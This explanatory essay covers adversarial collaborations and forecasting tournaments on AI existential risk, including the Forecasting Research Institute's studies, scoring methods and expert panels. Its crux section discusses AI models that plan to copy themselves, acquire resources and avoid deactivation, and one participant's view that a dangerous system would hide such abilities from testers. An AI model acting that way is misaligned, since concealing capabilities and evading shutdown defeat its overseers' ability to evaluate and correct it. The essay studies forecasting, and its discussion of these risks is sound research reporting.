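Joint studies by opponents sometimes work very well. Kahneman reported in 2010 that people's day-to-day happiness stops rising once they earn about $75,000 a year, while Matthew Killingsworth reported in 2021 that it keeps rising. With Mellers's help, they reanalysed Killingsworth's data and agreed in 2023 that happiness levels off only for roughly the unhappiest fifth of people. But they already had data that could settle their dispute, and agreement is harder for opponents who disagree about a whole theory or about the next 75 years.

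### Consciousness and political rigidity

In 2025 a group of laboratories called the Cogitate Consortium published a test of two theories of consciousness. According to global workspace theory, people become conscious of something when the brain broadcasts it widely, and the front of the brain plays a central role. Integrated information theory places consciousness mainly in tightly connected networks at the back. Supporters of both theories agreed on predictions in advance, and researchers with no stake in either theory recorded the brain activity of 256 people as they looked at images.

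Both theories failed at least one test. Workspace theorists had predicted a burst of activity at the front of the brain when an image vanished, and the researchers mostly didn't find it. Integrated information theorists had predicted that areas at the back would stay synchronised for as long as the image was visible, but those areas didn't. Neither camp gave up its theory. The joint test didn't ease the dispute in the wider field either. After the first results came out in 2023, 124 researchers signed a letter calling integrated information theory pseudoscience. The test did produce results on predictions agreed in advance, which are useful to anyone who hasn't chosen a side.

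Bowes, Clark and colleagues (*Political Psychology*, 2025) jointly studied whether conservatives are more rigid thinkers than liberals. Some of the team had published evidence that they are, some that both sides are equally rigid, and some that extremists on both sides are more rigid. They listed 44 ways that researchers had measured rigidity and threw out any that even one member thought was flawed or biased. The only measure left was how far people change their minds when they see evidence.

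They then showed Americans political claims, such as that the economy does better under Democratic presidents, along with evidence for them. They had chosen a set of claims that favoured neither side overall. A moderator who had not helped design the study ran the analysis. In the second of two experiments, liberals moved an average of 14.7 points towards the evidence, out of a possible 100, and conservatives moved 12.8. Extremists moved slightly less than moderates.

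Everyone on the team accepted these numbers, but they recognised that both people who think conservatives are more rigid and people who think the two sides are alike would see support for their view. This was partly because the team had chosen not to decide beforehand how large a difference would matter. They reasonably thought any cut-off would be arbitrary, but without one, each camp could decide afterwards whether two points was a lot. The team conceded that "researchers (including us) may need to update our beliefs", but a member who doesn't want to can still say that one of the other 43 measures would have given a different answer.

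### Who took part in the AI study

A 2022 tournament revealed a wide gap between AI specialists and generalist forecasters, and four months of discussion didn't materially move either side (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*). Some readers thought the participants hadn't engaged with each other enough. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, designed its 2023 follow-up project partly to test that complaint. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes the project. Rosenberg and Karger (2025) later published the work in *Risk Analysis* as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*.

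The institute recruited 11 sceptics from the tournament who had put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 below 1%. Nine were superforecasters (generalists with a track record of accurate short-range forecasts) and two were specialists. It also recruited 11 concerned people, whom it expected to put the chance of catastrophe above 10%. They were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject. Staff at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds AI safety work and paid for the study, recommended many of the concerned group.

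Every participant estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The study defined this as human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, with fewer than a million people alive or a world economy under $1 trillion a year. Participants argued on a private forum, and every two weeks each had a video call with an opponent, in which the two summarised each other's views. Moderators joined about 35 of the calls.

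The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. The sceptics had extra reading that made the case for worrying about AI, and most attended question sessions with experts on AI risk. The concerned group had no equivalent reading or sessions making the case for scepticism. The study was therefore a better test of whether sceptics would raise their estimates than of whether worried people would lower theirs.

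Unlike in Kahneman's version, the participants weren't the authors, and no experiment could show who was right about 2100. The participants instead looked for cruxes, questions whose answers would change a person's estimate of the main risk. Nearly all of their cruxes would have an answer by 2030.

### Who moved, and why

The sceptics' median estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and none raised theirs.

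| Before | After | Reason for the change |
|---|---|---|
| 65% | 55% | AI might take over without killing everyone |
| 60% | 30% | More public awareness of the danger |
| 25% | 20% | People in positions of influence took the danger more seriously than expected |
| 22.9% | 17.5% | Modern humans' effect on other human species was a less bleak precedent than expected |
| 21% | 18% | Hadn't properly considered regulation before |
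| 4% | 2.4% | None given |

Three of the six credited public attention or regulation rather than their opponents' arguments. GPT-4 had come out in March 2023, and governments and the public were starting to react to it. One of these three gave the median estimate both before and after, so the fall in the median from 25% to 20% is poor evidence that talking to sceptics makes people less worried.

The person who went from 65% to 55% did credit the discussions for the change, but had only moved ten points of probability from extinction to a future in which AI takes control and some people survive. This shift lowered their answer to the study's question without making AI seem much safer.

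The institute had also picked people because they gave very high or very low answers. Such people tend to give less extreme answers the next time, even if they have learned nothing, so some movement towards the middle was likely.

Five sceptics raised their estimates, four lowered them and one corrected a typing error. Their median rose slightly, but their mean fell from 0.54% to 0.46%. One sceptic, who had started at one in 100 million, thought there was about a 50% chance that he would change his forecast in the next seven years, and that any change would almost certainly be upwards. The averaging rule described earlier implied that his estimate was too low, so he multiplied it by ten. He said he used "very little in the way of logic" when he later multiplied it by ten again.

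### What a crux is worth

A good crux has to be able to change someone's mind and also has to have a reasonable chance of doing so. The study combines the two in a measure called the value of information. Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of a concerned person who puts the chance of catastrophe at 25%. She thinks there is a 20% chance that some reassuring event will happen by 2030. If it does, her estimate will fall to 6.2%, and if it doesn't, it will rise to 29.7%. These average 25%, as they must:

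(20% × 6.2%) + (80% × 29.7%) = 25%

To find out how much she expects to learn, take a measure of how unsure she is now and compare it with how unsure she expects to be afterwards. For an estimate *p*, the measure is:

uncertainty = −*p* × ln(*p*) − (1 − *p*) × ln(1 − *p*)

Like the measure in the test of belief movement, it is greatest at 50% and zero at 0% or 100%. The logarithms make it more sensitive to changes in small probabilities, which matters when some people start at 0.1%. Her uncertainty is 0.562 at 25%, 0.232 at 6.2% and 0.608 at 29.7%. The last figure is higher than the first because 29.7% is closer to 50%. Her expected uncertainty after 2030 is:

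(20% × 0.232) + (80% × 0.608) = 0.533

She therefore expects this crux to remove 0.029 of her original 0.562 of uncertainty, or about 5%. Knowing whether the catastrophe would happen would remove all of it. For at least half of the concerned group, the best question in the study was expected to remove at least 5% of their uncertainty. The equivalent figure for sceptics was almost 10%, though they had much less uncertainty to remove.

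A dramatic event can be worth less than this if it is unlikely. The median concerned participant would lower their estimate to 2% if most people who had thought carefully about the problem of controlling advanced AI agreed on a theoretical solution. But they saw only a 5% chance of this happening by 2030, and the question was worth about 1.5% as much to them as an oracle.

Participants and organisers suggested about 250 possible cruxes, and the organisers turned the most promising into forecasting questions. For six of these questions, the median person on each side expected that learning the answer would not change their estimate of the risk. The six included two subjects that people who argue about AI risk discuss at length, namely whether American economic growth would average at least 4% a year to 2030 and whether the government would require tests of AI systems before release.

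### The best crux closes a twentieth of the gap

Evidence that would change one person's mind wouldn't necessarily bring two people closer together, so the study also compared every sceptic with every concerned participant, making 121 pairs. The best crux for reducing disagreement was whether an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, such as METR, would conclude by the end of 2030 that the most advanced models could plan how to copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid deactivation outside a controlled environment.

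The table shows the answers of the pair that the researchers used as typical.

| | Sceptic's estimate | Concerned person's estimate | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the answer | 0.2% | 22.9% | 22.7 |
| If testers find these abilities | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 |
| If they don't | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 |

The sceptic gave a 15% chance that testers would find the abilities and the concerned person gave 31.5%. The study blends these to get about 22.2%, so the expected gap is:

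(22.2% × 30.3) + (77.8% × 19.2) ≈ 21.7 points

That is one percentage point less than before, or about 5% of the gap. The study's own measure, which uses logarithms, gives 5.35%. The sceptic's estimate hardly changes either way. Their estimates get closer only if years pass without the abilities appearing, which would make the concerned person less worried. If the abilities appear, the gap in percentage points grows.

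Other participants interpreted the same question very differently. If testers found the abilities, one concerned participant would have lowered their estimate from 60% to 3%, reasoning that a dangerous system clever enough to have them wouldn't reveal them. Five others would have raised their estimates by 5 to 20 percentage points. Two sceptics, at 0.02% and 0.5%, would both have raised theirs to 5%.

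The question can stay open until 31 December 2030, and so far no evaluator seems to have announced a finding that meets all three conditions. Even a positive answer might not settle much. One sceptic pointed out that a model could technically meet the conditions but only barely, and another thought safety organisations had "powerful incentives" to say that a model had met them.

Some striking AI achievements would hardly affect the dispute. The participants forecast whether, by 2030, AI would solve at least one of a list of famous mathematical problems still unsolved in 2023. The median sceptic gave this a 20% chance and the median concerned participant 10%. Neither group thought it would change the risk much. The concerned group's median estimate of the risk was 20% if AI solved one of the problems and about 24% if it didn't, and the sceptics' medians were 0.12% and 0.10%.

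### Waiting for colleagues to move

Of the questions due to be answered by 2030, the most valuable to each group was whether people like themselves would change their minds. The concerned group's question was whether at least three of five named AI safety researchers would halve their estimates. The median concerned participant gave this a 20% chance and would lower their own estimate to 6% if it happened. Most sceptics who answered the question wouldn't change their estimates at all. The sceptics' top question was whether the median superforecaster from the 2022 tournament would come to put the chance of extinction from AI at 5% or more. If that happened, the median sceptic would raise their estimate to 1%.

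Rosenberg and colleagues think people were mostly treating their peers as a source of information. If five careful researchers whose reasoning you trust all become less worried, they have probably seen something that would convince you too. It is sensible to rely on their judgment, as most people do with doctors. Rosenberg and colleagues also allow that some of the effect could be deference to the group, and their data can't distinguish between the two explanations.

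Even when researchers have good reason to consider each other's opinions, doing so can mislead outsiders. Suppose ten researchers have each seen some mildly reassuring evidence, and each will lower her estimate publicly once three others have done so. None will go first, so an outsider will see ten unchanged estimates. If three lower their estimates for good reasons, the other seven may follow without looking at the evidence, and the outsider will count ten independent changes of mind instead of three. Anyone who lowers an estimate should therefore say how much of the change comes from evidence they have examined and how much from other people's opinions. One sceptic in the study who doubled his forecast attributed the change to the "wisdom of the crowds", because most people's forecasts were higher than his.

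The answer to the same question would probably also push the two groups further apart. In one pair, the concerned person put the risk at 30%, and would lower that to 15% if the safety researchers became less worried but raise it to about 34% if they didn't. The sceptic's estimate would stay near zero either way. Both people thought the researchers were unlikely to change their minds, so the gap would probably grow.

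### Why they stayed so far apart

Misunderstanding doesn't explain much of the disagreement. In a survey at the end, each side listed the other's best arguments in much the same terms as the other side did. Summarising an argument is easier than appreciating its strength, and three concerned participants were dissatisfied with the sceptics as a group. But the two sides had much more contact than in the 2022 tournament and still didn't come together, as critics of that tournament had thought they would.

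Different expectations about the next few years don't seem to explain much of the disagreement either, though the evidence for this is weaker because the 5% figure is for a single question. The researchers never asked what people would believe if several surprising things happened together, and we can't work that out by adding up the separate answers.

People may also be bad at predicting how events will change their estimates. Concerned participants mostly said that new AI policies wouldn't change their estimates much, yet three of them lowered their estimates during the project because of public attention or likely regulation. The organisers also asked twice how a pair of escalating disasters caused by AI would affect participants' estimates. Concerned participants gave a median of 37%, well above their starting estimate, when they spent ten minutes on the question, but 17%, below their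 starting estimate, when they spent an hour on it. A promise to lower an estimate after a particular result is unreliable if thinking about it for longer would reverse the answer.

The two groups disagreed more about timing. Both thought AI would probably outperform people at nearly all economically important mental work by 2100, with median probabilities of 90% among the sceptics and 88% among the concerned. But the concerned group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the concerned group 40%, that AI would cause at least one of several very bad outcomes within the next thousand years, such as extinction, the loss of half the population or widespread misery.

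The two groups' answers to the thousand-year question don't show that they agreed about the danger and differed only about dates. That question covers much more than extinction, and forecasters face no penalty for getting it wrong, because nobody alive will see a forecast for the year 3023 scored. Someone deciding what to do about AI this decade also needs to know whether the danger comes in 20 years or 400. The original dispute was also about more than whether a few people would survive. The median estimates of the chance that, at some point before 2100, AI kills more than 60% of humanity within five years were still 1% and 32%.

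The deepest difference was in the two sides' starting assumptions. Sceptics said that many things would have to go wrong for humanity to die out, while concerned participants said that many things would have to go right for it to survive. Suppose there are ten steps, each with a 70% chance, so that all ten happen only about 3% of the time (0.7^10). If extinction requires all ten, its probability is about 3%, but if survival requires all ten, the probability of extinction is about 97%. The study found no experiment that would show which outcome requires the long chain of events.

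Another possible explanation is that the participants learned very little about AI from one another. They mostly exchanged arguments that people had been making for years. Someone who receives little new evidence shouldn't change their estimate much, so the participants weren't necessarily being stubborn. But their small changes do show that they gave little weight to each other's judgement. If two people with estimates of 0.1% and 25% trusted each other as much as themselves and took the geometric mean of their odds, both would end up at about 1.8%. Nobody who started near either figure moved nearly that far.

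It is harder to tell whether fear of colleagues kept participants from changing sides. The report withheld their names, which should have made changing sides easier, and almost nobody came close to doing so. But they had joined the project as representatives of one side, and speaking for it for eight weeks may have made it harder to leave.

### Is it enough to find the disagreement?

Some people think an adversarial collaboration has succeeded once the opponents know exactly what they disagree about, and there is a good case for this. The study gave funders a reason not to pay for research on AI and economic growth in the hope of settling the argument about extinction. It also showed that the two sides need different evidence. The concerned group's best questions were mostly about whether researchers could keep AI under control, while the sceptics wanted to know whether anything could kill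 everyone and whether AI would try to gain power.

Opponents may also not need to agree on a number to agree on a policy. Several sceptics were uncomfortable with their own low estimates. One said that a 1% and a 25% chance of AI killing 60% of humanity were both "too damn high" and should prompt the same response.

But the study didn't find the source of most of the disagreement. If the best question accounts for 5% of the gap, calling the rest a difference in worldview mainly labels it without explaining it. With only 11 people on each side, the ranking of many of the questions could also easily be due to chance. Nor does the study help an outsider judge whether the danger is nearer 0.1% or 20%, because 22 people chosen for their disagreement can't show which estimate is more common among experts, let alone which is right.

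The most useful product for a field that wants to lower its estimate credibly may be the written record of what each person said would change their mind. The institute could ask the same 22 people for new estimates after most of the questions close in 2030. If someone said in 2023 that they would go from 25% to 23% if testers found no dangerous abilities, and they then do so, outsiders can check that small revision against the record. If their estimate stays at 25% despite that result, they should at least have to explain why.

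## Can forecasting tournaments show whose estimate to trust?

When neither side of a dispute can persuade the other, an outsider can still ask which side has been right more often. A forecasting tournament provides a record of this. Many people give probabilities for the same questions, and the organisers score them once the answers are known. Someone who has been right about hundreds of elections and oil prices deserves some trust, even from people who distrust her motives. But her skill may not carry over to human extinction, which is a very different subject.

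### How scoring works

Most tournaments use the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the probability someone gave and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A forecaster who gives an 80% chance of rain scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if it rains and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it stays dry. Lower scores are better, and someone who always says 50% always scores 0.25.

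Squaring the error makes honesty the best strategy. Suppose she really thinks the chance of rain is 70%. If she says so, her expected score is:

(70% × 0.09) + (30% × 0.49) = 0.21

If she exaggerates to 90%, it gets worse:

(70% × 0.01) + (30% × 0.81) = 0.25

Over many questions, the scores separate good forecasters from mediocre ones. *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* (2024) gives a score of 0.146 for superforecasters' combined forecasts and 0.195 for regular forecasters' (lower is better). Scores from different tournaments may not be comparable, because some tournaments add the squared errors for both outcomes, which doubles every score. The paper also cautions that tournament questions are much tidier than real problems.

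### Too rare and too far away

In 2022 one group of forecasters put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and another put it at 0.38%. If humanity survives, their squared errors will be 0.0009 and 0.00001. Like the safety record of recombinant DNA, survival would be weak evidence for the lower estimate, with a likelihood ratio of only about 1.03. If humanity dies out, the higher estimate will have the smaller error, but nobody will be alive to score the forecasts.

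Scores would be much more informative if there were 100 separate dangers and the groups disagreed about each in the same way. The chance that none of the 100 happened would be 5% if the 3% estimate were right, and 68% if the 0.38% estimate were right. If none happened, that would favour the lower estimate by about 14 to 1. Insurers can learn about house fires this way because they observe many houses, but there is only one human species to observe.

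Long-range forecasts pose a separate problem. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023), in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, scored forecasts from 1988 and 1997 about which countries would get nuclear weapons and which borders would change over the next 5, 10 and 25 years. Specialists beat generalists on nuclear weapons but not on borders, where accuracy also fell faster with time. The samples were small and the forecasters had been rushed. The researchers had also chosen things that change in 5 to 25% of cases over 25 years, so that there would be some changes to score.

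They also rescored the forecasts as if history had gone differently, which showed that even a long record depends partly on luck. The specialists' advantage would have been larger if Iran had built a bomb before 2022, and it would have disappeared if there had been a nuclear war.

Long-range estimates can also be wrong because of bad arithmetic. A constant 1% chance of nuclear war each year means a 63.4% chance of at least one over a century (1 − 0.99^100). Some people add the yearly chances and get 100%, while others average them and get 1%. Before trusting anyone's figure for 2100, an outsider could ask for their figure for one year and check whether the two are consistent.

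In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022), Ezra Karger, Pavel Atanasov and Philip Tetlock concluded that ordinary forecasting tournaments are poorly suited to existential risk because feedback is slow and good short-run proxies for long-run outcomes are hard to find. They recommended also scoring people on how well they predict other forecasters' judgements.

### Paying people to predict each other

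*Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) describes a method in which organisers divide skilled forecasters into separate groups and pay each person according to how close her forecast is to the other group's median. If she expects the others to research the question carefully, her best strategy is to do the same.

In one example, Anna, Bob and Charlie estimate how many people pandemics will kill in the next century. Answering zero takes no effort, arriving at 100 million takes a quick search, and arriving at 500 million takes serious modelling. They win a prize only if all three give the same number, so they could all be lazy and say zero. But if Bob and Charlie know that Anna always does the work, they have to do it too to win.

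Rewarding people for matching the forecasts of a superforecaster panel did well in a June 2021 experiment, in which 1,284 people forecast things like COVID-19 cases and oil prices at the end of the month. One group could win prizes for accuracy, another for matching the panel, and a third by lottery. On the main measure, the accuracy and matching groups were about equally accurate, and both beat the lottery group. On a second measure, which covered the whole range of outcomes people considered, the matching group did slightly worse than the accuracy group.

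Those questions had answers within four weeks, so strangers could naturally converge on the truth. For extinction by 2100, they may find it easier to converge on a shared assumption. A forecaster who believes the chance is 5% but expects the other group's median to be 0.5% will earn most by saying 0.5%. Karger and colleagues recognise this danger and reply that forecasters with strong records have little reason to expect bias from one another. That is reasonable for questions like the ones they earned their records on, but if they all share a mistake about AI, each will earn most by giving the mistaken estimate.

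Agreement is also weaker evidence when people are paid to agree. In a second study, two teams of a dozen forecasters reached similar views on how much various government policies would reduce COVID-19 deaths. Karger and colleagues think the resulting advice held up well in hindsight, which is better evidence for the method than the agreement.

### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute used both kinds of scoring in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. About half of the 169 participants were superforecasters, and the other half were specialists in subjects such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes the stages. Participants first forecast alone, and then discussed their forecasts in groups made up only of superforecasters or only of specialists. The organisers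 next merged each group of superforecasters with a group of specialists, and finally showed everyone the other groups' forecasts and arguments. Participants could change their answers at every stage, and could win money for accuracy and for persuasive explanations. For questions about years after 2030, the organisers used reciprocal scoring instead of the Brier score.

Rose Hadshar and the institute published the median answers about AI. They defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction as a population below 5,000.

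| Caused by AI | Superforecasters | AI specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe by 2100 | 2.13% | 12% |
| Extinction by 2030 | 0.0001% | 0.02% |
| Extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | 3% |
| Extinction by 2100, according to the fifth of each group with the best reciprocal scores | 0.088% | 0.24% |

The last row seems to be only weak evidence for the lower estimates. The people who best predicted others' answers were less worried, but the row includes only 16 superforecasters and five specialists. Superforecasters scored higher because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, while the two groups were about equally good at predicting specialists. Hadshar notes that superforecasters are a fairly small social group who have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts together. They may have scored higher because they already knew each other's views.

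The specialists' figures may also not represent specialists in general. Only 29 of them answered the extinction question. Readers of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* pointed out that about 42% of all experts in the tournament had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, where concern about AI is common, compared with 9% of superforecasters. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of superforecasters. The selection effect could have raised the specialists' median, as it can in any field built around a danger.

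The form of the question can matter even more. When the institute surveyed the public separately, people who answered in odds, such as 1 in 1,000, gave chances of extinction about a million times lower than people who answered in percentages. An institute employee expected a smaller effect among the tournament's participants, who were more used to probabilities or had already thought about the subject. But even a much smaller effect could be as large as the gap between 0.38% and 3%.

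In their journal article on the tournament, Karger and colleagues suggest that participants looked for evidence to confirm what they already believed because they didn't risk embarrassment over a forecast for 2100. They note that the people most worried about AI made extreme long-range forecasts but not extreme short-range ones. That pattern fits their explanation, but it would also appear if worried people expected the danger to come from machines nobody had built yet, so it does little to show which explanation is right.

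The two groups disagreed less about what to do. When the institute asked how to divide an extra $10,000 among efforts to avoid existential risks, both gave AI the largest share.

### Thirty-eight answers

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that superforecasters and specialists answering questions in their own field were almost equally accurate. The comparison uses the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions whose answers the institute knew by mid-2025. The best and worst groups of participants were 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that could easily be chance. Superforecasters and specialists both did much better than educated members of the public.

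Both groups also underestimated progress in AI. The table gives the probability each group had assigned to what actually happened.

| AI result | Superforecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
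| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Each row favours the specialists by a likelihood ratio of between about 2 and 4. Multiplying the four ratios gives about 65 to 1, but that is valid only for independent results, and one burst of progress in language models could produce all four of these. The combined ratio is probably much closer to that of a single row.

The specialists did worse on climate technology. In 2024, hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram, while the median forecast was $4.50 among superforecasters and $3.50 among specialists. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, but superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and specialists 0.60 million. Someone who expects every technology to advance quickly would forecast AI more accurately than hydrogen, so the AI results alone don't show that the specialists understood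 AI better.

Individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple rules, one assuming no change and the other extending the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than individual forecasts, and there was weak evidence that it beat the no-change rule, but it didn't beat the trend rule. This was partly because many questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't happen, so forecasters had little chance to show skill.

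### Should the superforecasters' estimate win?

The institute found that superforecasters were no more accurate than specialists in this tournament. This undermines the argument that outsiders should believe the superforecasters' lower estimate of the danger from AI because they are better at forecasting than specialists. The institute also found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on the 38 questions and their estimates of any long-term risk. Listening only to the most accurate participants would therefore give an outsider no consistent reason to move towards either 0.38% or 3%.

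Thirty-eight questions are a weak test, though. A real relationship between skill and beliefs about risk could be too small to show up, or could appear only on harder questions. More answers are due in 2030. Superforecasters' records on world politics are also a reason to give their opinions some weight, but some other forecasters with strong records give higher estimates. One reader of the institute's 2023 announcement listed a few who had done well in public contests and whose estimates of the risk from AI were higher than the average superforecaster's. The list was short, and the reader admitted he had noticed these forecasters partly because they agreed with him.

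If superforecasters were wrong about the speed of AI, they should probably raise their estimate of the danger. After the tournament, 78 of them gave a median extinction risk from AI of 0.225% by 2100. When asked to assume that AI able to replace human labour cheaply would exist by 2070, they put the risk of human extinction at 1%. The specialists who answered went from 2% to 6%. The second question didn't specify that AI would be the cause, so the comparison is rough. The specialists' estimate was about nine times the superforecasters' before the assumption and six times afterwards, so faster progress explains only a small part of the disagreement, as the joint study of 2023 also suggested.

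An outsider who trusts both groups equally can combine their estimates, but the result depends on the method. Averaging 0.38% and 3% gives 1.7%, while taking the geometric mean of the odds gives 1.1%. Either is a reasonable working figure, as long as nobody presents it as a tournament result.

### Asking the same people again

The institute now also runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which began in June 2025 and surveys more than 300 experts, 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public. Many of the same people answer repeatedly, so LEAP can show whether individuals have changed their minds, which a survey of new respondents can't.

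In spring 2026 the panel again answered a question about how important AI would be by 2040. On the question's scale, 7 is a technology of the decade, like credit cards, and 8 is a technology of the century, like electricity. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares the answers of the 264 experts and superforecasters who responded both times. In nine months, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, so the gap between them fell by about half. But 74% of people stayed within one point of their earlier answer, and 11% lowered it by more than a point.

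A forecaster can expect AI to matter more without expecting it to be more dangerous. About 70% of superforecasters and 58% of experts thought AI's effect on the United States over the next 20 years would be positive.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the experts' median chance of an AI catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years. In the slow scenario, AI in 2030 is a capable assistant, while in the rapid one it can match or surpass the best people at mental and physical tasks.

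| AI progress by 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Suppose an expert agrees with the last column and, leaving aside anything in between, gives a 30% chance to rapid progress. Her estimate for 2100 is then:

(30% × 10%) + (70% × 2%) = 4.4%

By the end of 2030 her estimate should have moved to about 10% or about 2%. She has said in advance what would make her more or less worried, and outsiders will be able to see much of the evidence for themselves.

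The AI specialists in the 2022 tournament gave a median of 12% for the same size of catastrophe by 2100, and the 2026 panel gives 10% even if progress is rapid. This difference doesn't show that anyone lowered an estimate, because LEAP's experts are mostly different people and include many economists and policy researchers. A journalist could easily misreport it as evidence that experts have become less worried.

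Superforecasters don't always give lower estimates than experts. The panel's median superforecaster gave a 70% chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050, while the median expert gave 62%.

### The 23% that wasn't a probability

When the institute published LEAP's first results in 2025, it reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of rapid AI progress by 2030. Readers noticed that the panel had instead predicted what percentage of its members would choose each scenario as the closest match to reality in December 2030.

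The share of experts a forecaster expects to call progress rapid can be very different from the probability she gives to rapid progress. One expert might be almost certain that progress will be moderate, but expect 23% of her colleagues to call it rapid anyway. Another might see a 23% chance that everyone will call it rapid and a 77% chance that nobody will. Both would forecast a share of 23%, but the first thinks rapid progress is very unlikely and the second gives it nearly a one in four chance. Treating that share as a probability is like reading a forecast that a candidate will get 55% of the vote as a 55% chance that she will win.

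The institute first added that the figure concerned which scenario would match best. After further criticism, it rewrote the report to say that the average expert expected 23% of panel members to choose the rapid scenario, and it added a dated note to its announcement in November 2025. The correction changed the stated meaning of the number but not anyone's estimate. The institute could make it quickly because it had published the exact wording of the question, so outsiders could check the summary against it.

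### Who was right about the last 18 months?

In October 2026, the writer Benjamin Todd compared forecasts of AI progress with what had happened since early 2025 (*Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*). He found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated AI progress the most. Experts did somewhat better, and the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic.

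Forecasters made some of their largest errors on mathematics. In a survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers in December 2024, the median respondent didn't expect AI to solve a mathematics problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems until about 2054. OpenAI announced in September 2026 that AI had solved one. Todd had given AI a 7% chance of doing so by the end of 2027. He had also expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026, but it had reached 94% by September.

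Todd argued in 2025 that AI as capable as people might arrive by 2030, so finding that nearly everyone was too cautious suits his case. He admits that he was too slow as well, but this isn't really an admission against his interest, because it makes his original argument look stronger. However, he compares numbers that other people published with results anyone can look up, and he reports evidence on the other side. Most forecasters correctly expected no large effects on economic growth or employment by now, and his own forecast of AI companies' revenue may prove too high.

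Lifland and Kokotajlo reported a result against their own interest. They had helped write AI 2027, a well-known scenario of extremely fast progress. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) found in February that progress on the things they could measure had gone at about 65% of the pace they had predicted. In July they raised this estimate to about 75%. The scenario therefore overestimated the pace of progress, whereas the experts had underestimated it.

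AI systems can now forecast ordinary events about as well as the best people, but *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) notes that they have underestimated AI progress too. In summer 2026 the best human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year. One such miss proves little, because events with a 5% chance should happen one time in 20. Errors in the same direction every year are harder to excuse.

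A forecaster could try to fix this by extending the trend, as the simple rule in the 2022 tournament did, but the forecast's accuracy would depend on which years they chose to extend. Todd says that many of his early forecasts were too low because he couldn't tell in early 2025 whether the recent acceleration would last, and he often chose a figure halfway between the old trend and the new one.

Todd's findings are all evidence about how fast AI improves. People who think capable AI is dangerous should now expect the danger sooner, but someone who thinks it is safe can accept them all and keep a low estimate.

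### Preparing a revision in advance

A conditional forecast gives the probability of one thing if another happens. It can link a risk estimate that nobody can score to an event that people can check. *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, a 2025 study by the Forecasting Research Institute, collected conditional forecasts from 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 top forecasters. They estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic killing more than 100,000 in 2028, either deliberately or by accident.

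| Assumption | Median expert's estimate for the year |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of specialists on a difficult test | 1.5% |
| AI greatly increases what non-experts can do | 1.25% |
| The same, but with strong safeguards | 0.4% |

The safeguards were measures by AI companies to stop users from bypassing their models' restrictions, and a legal requirement that companies selling synthetic genetic material screen their customers and orders.

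Under the averaging rule, an expert who held both views in the first two rows could give AI at most a 20% chance of passing the test in time, because 20% × 1.5% already equals 0.3%. If she gave it a 10% chance, her estimate if AI didn't pass would have to be about 0.17%. She would therefore have to raise her estimate a lot if AI passed and lower it by less if it didn't.

Most participants expected that AI wouldn't pass the test until after 2030. The institute and its partner SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 model had already passed it by April 2025, within months of the survey. An expert who had given the median answers should then have raised her estimate from 0.3% to 1.5%, unless she had a good reason to think the test mattered less than she had said. She might have had one, because a test score doesn't measure how much a model helps someone in practice. Researchers have since studied that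 in laboratory trials with novices.

The last two rows, by contrast, set out a downward revision in advance. If AI does greatly increase what non-experts can do, and governments and companies then adopt the safeguards, an expert who lowers her estimate from 1.25% to 0.4% will be doing what she said she would. Colleagues could still argue about whether the safeguards work, but would find it harder to accuse her of backing down.

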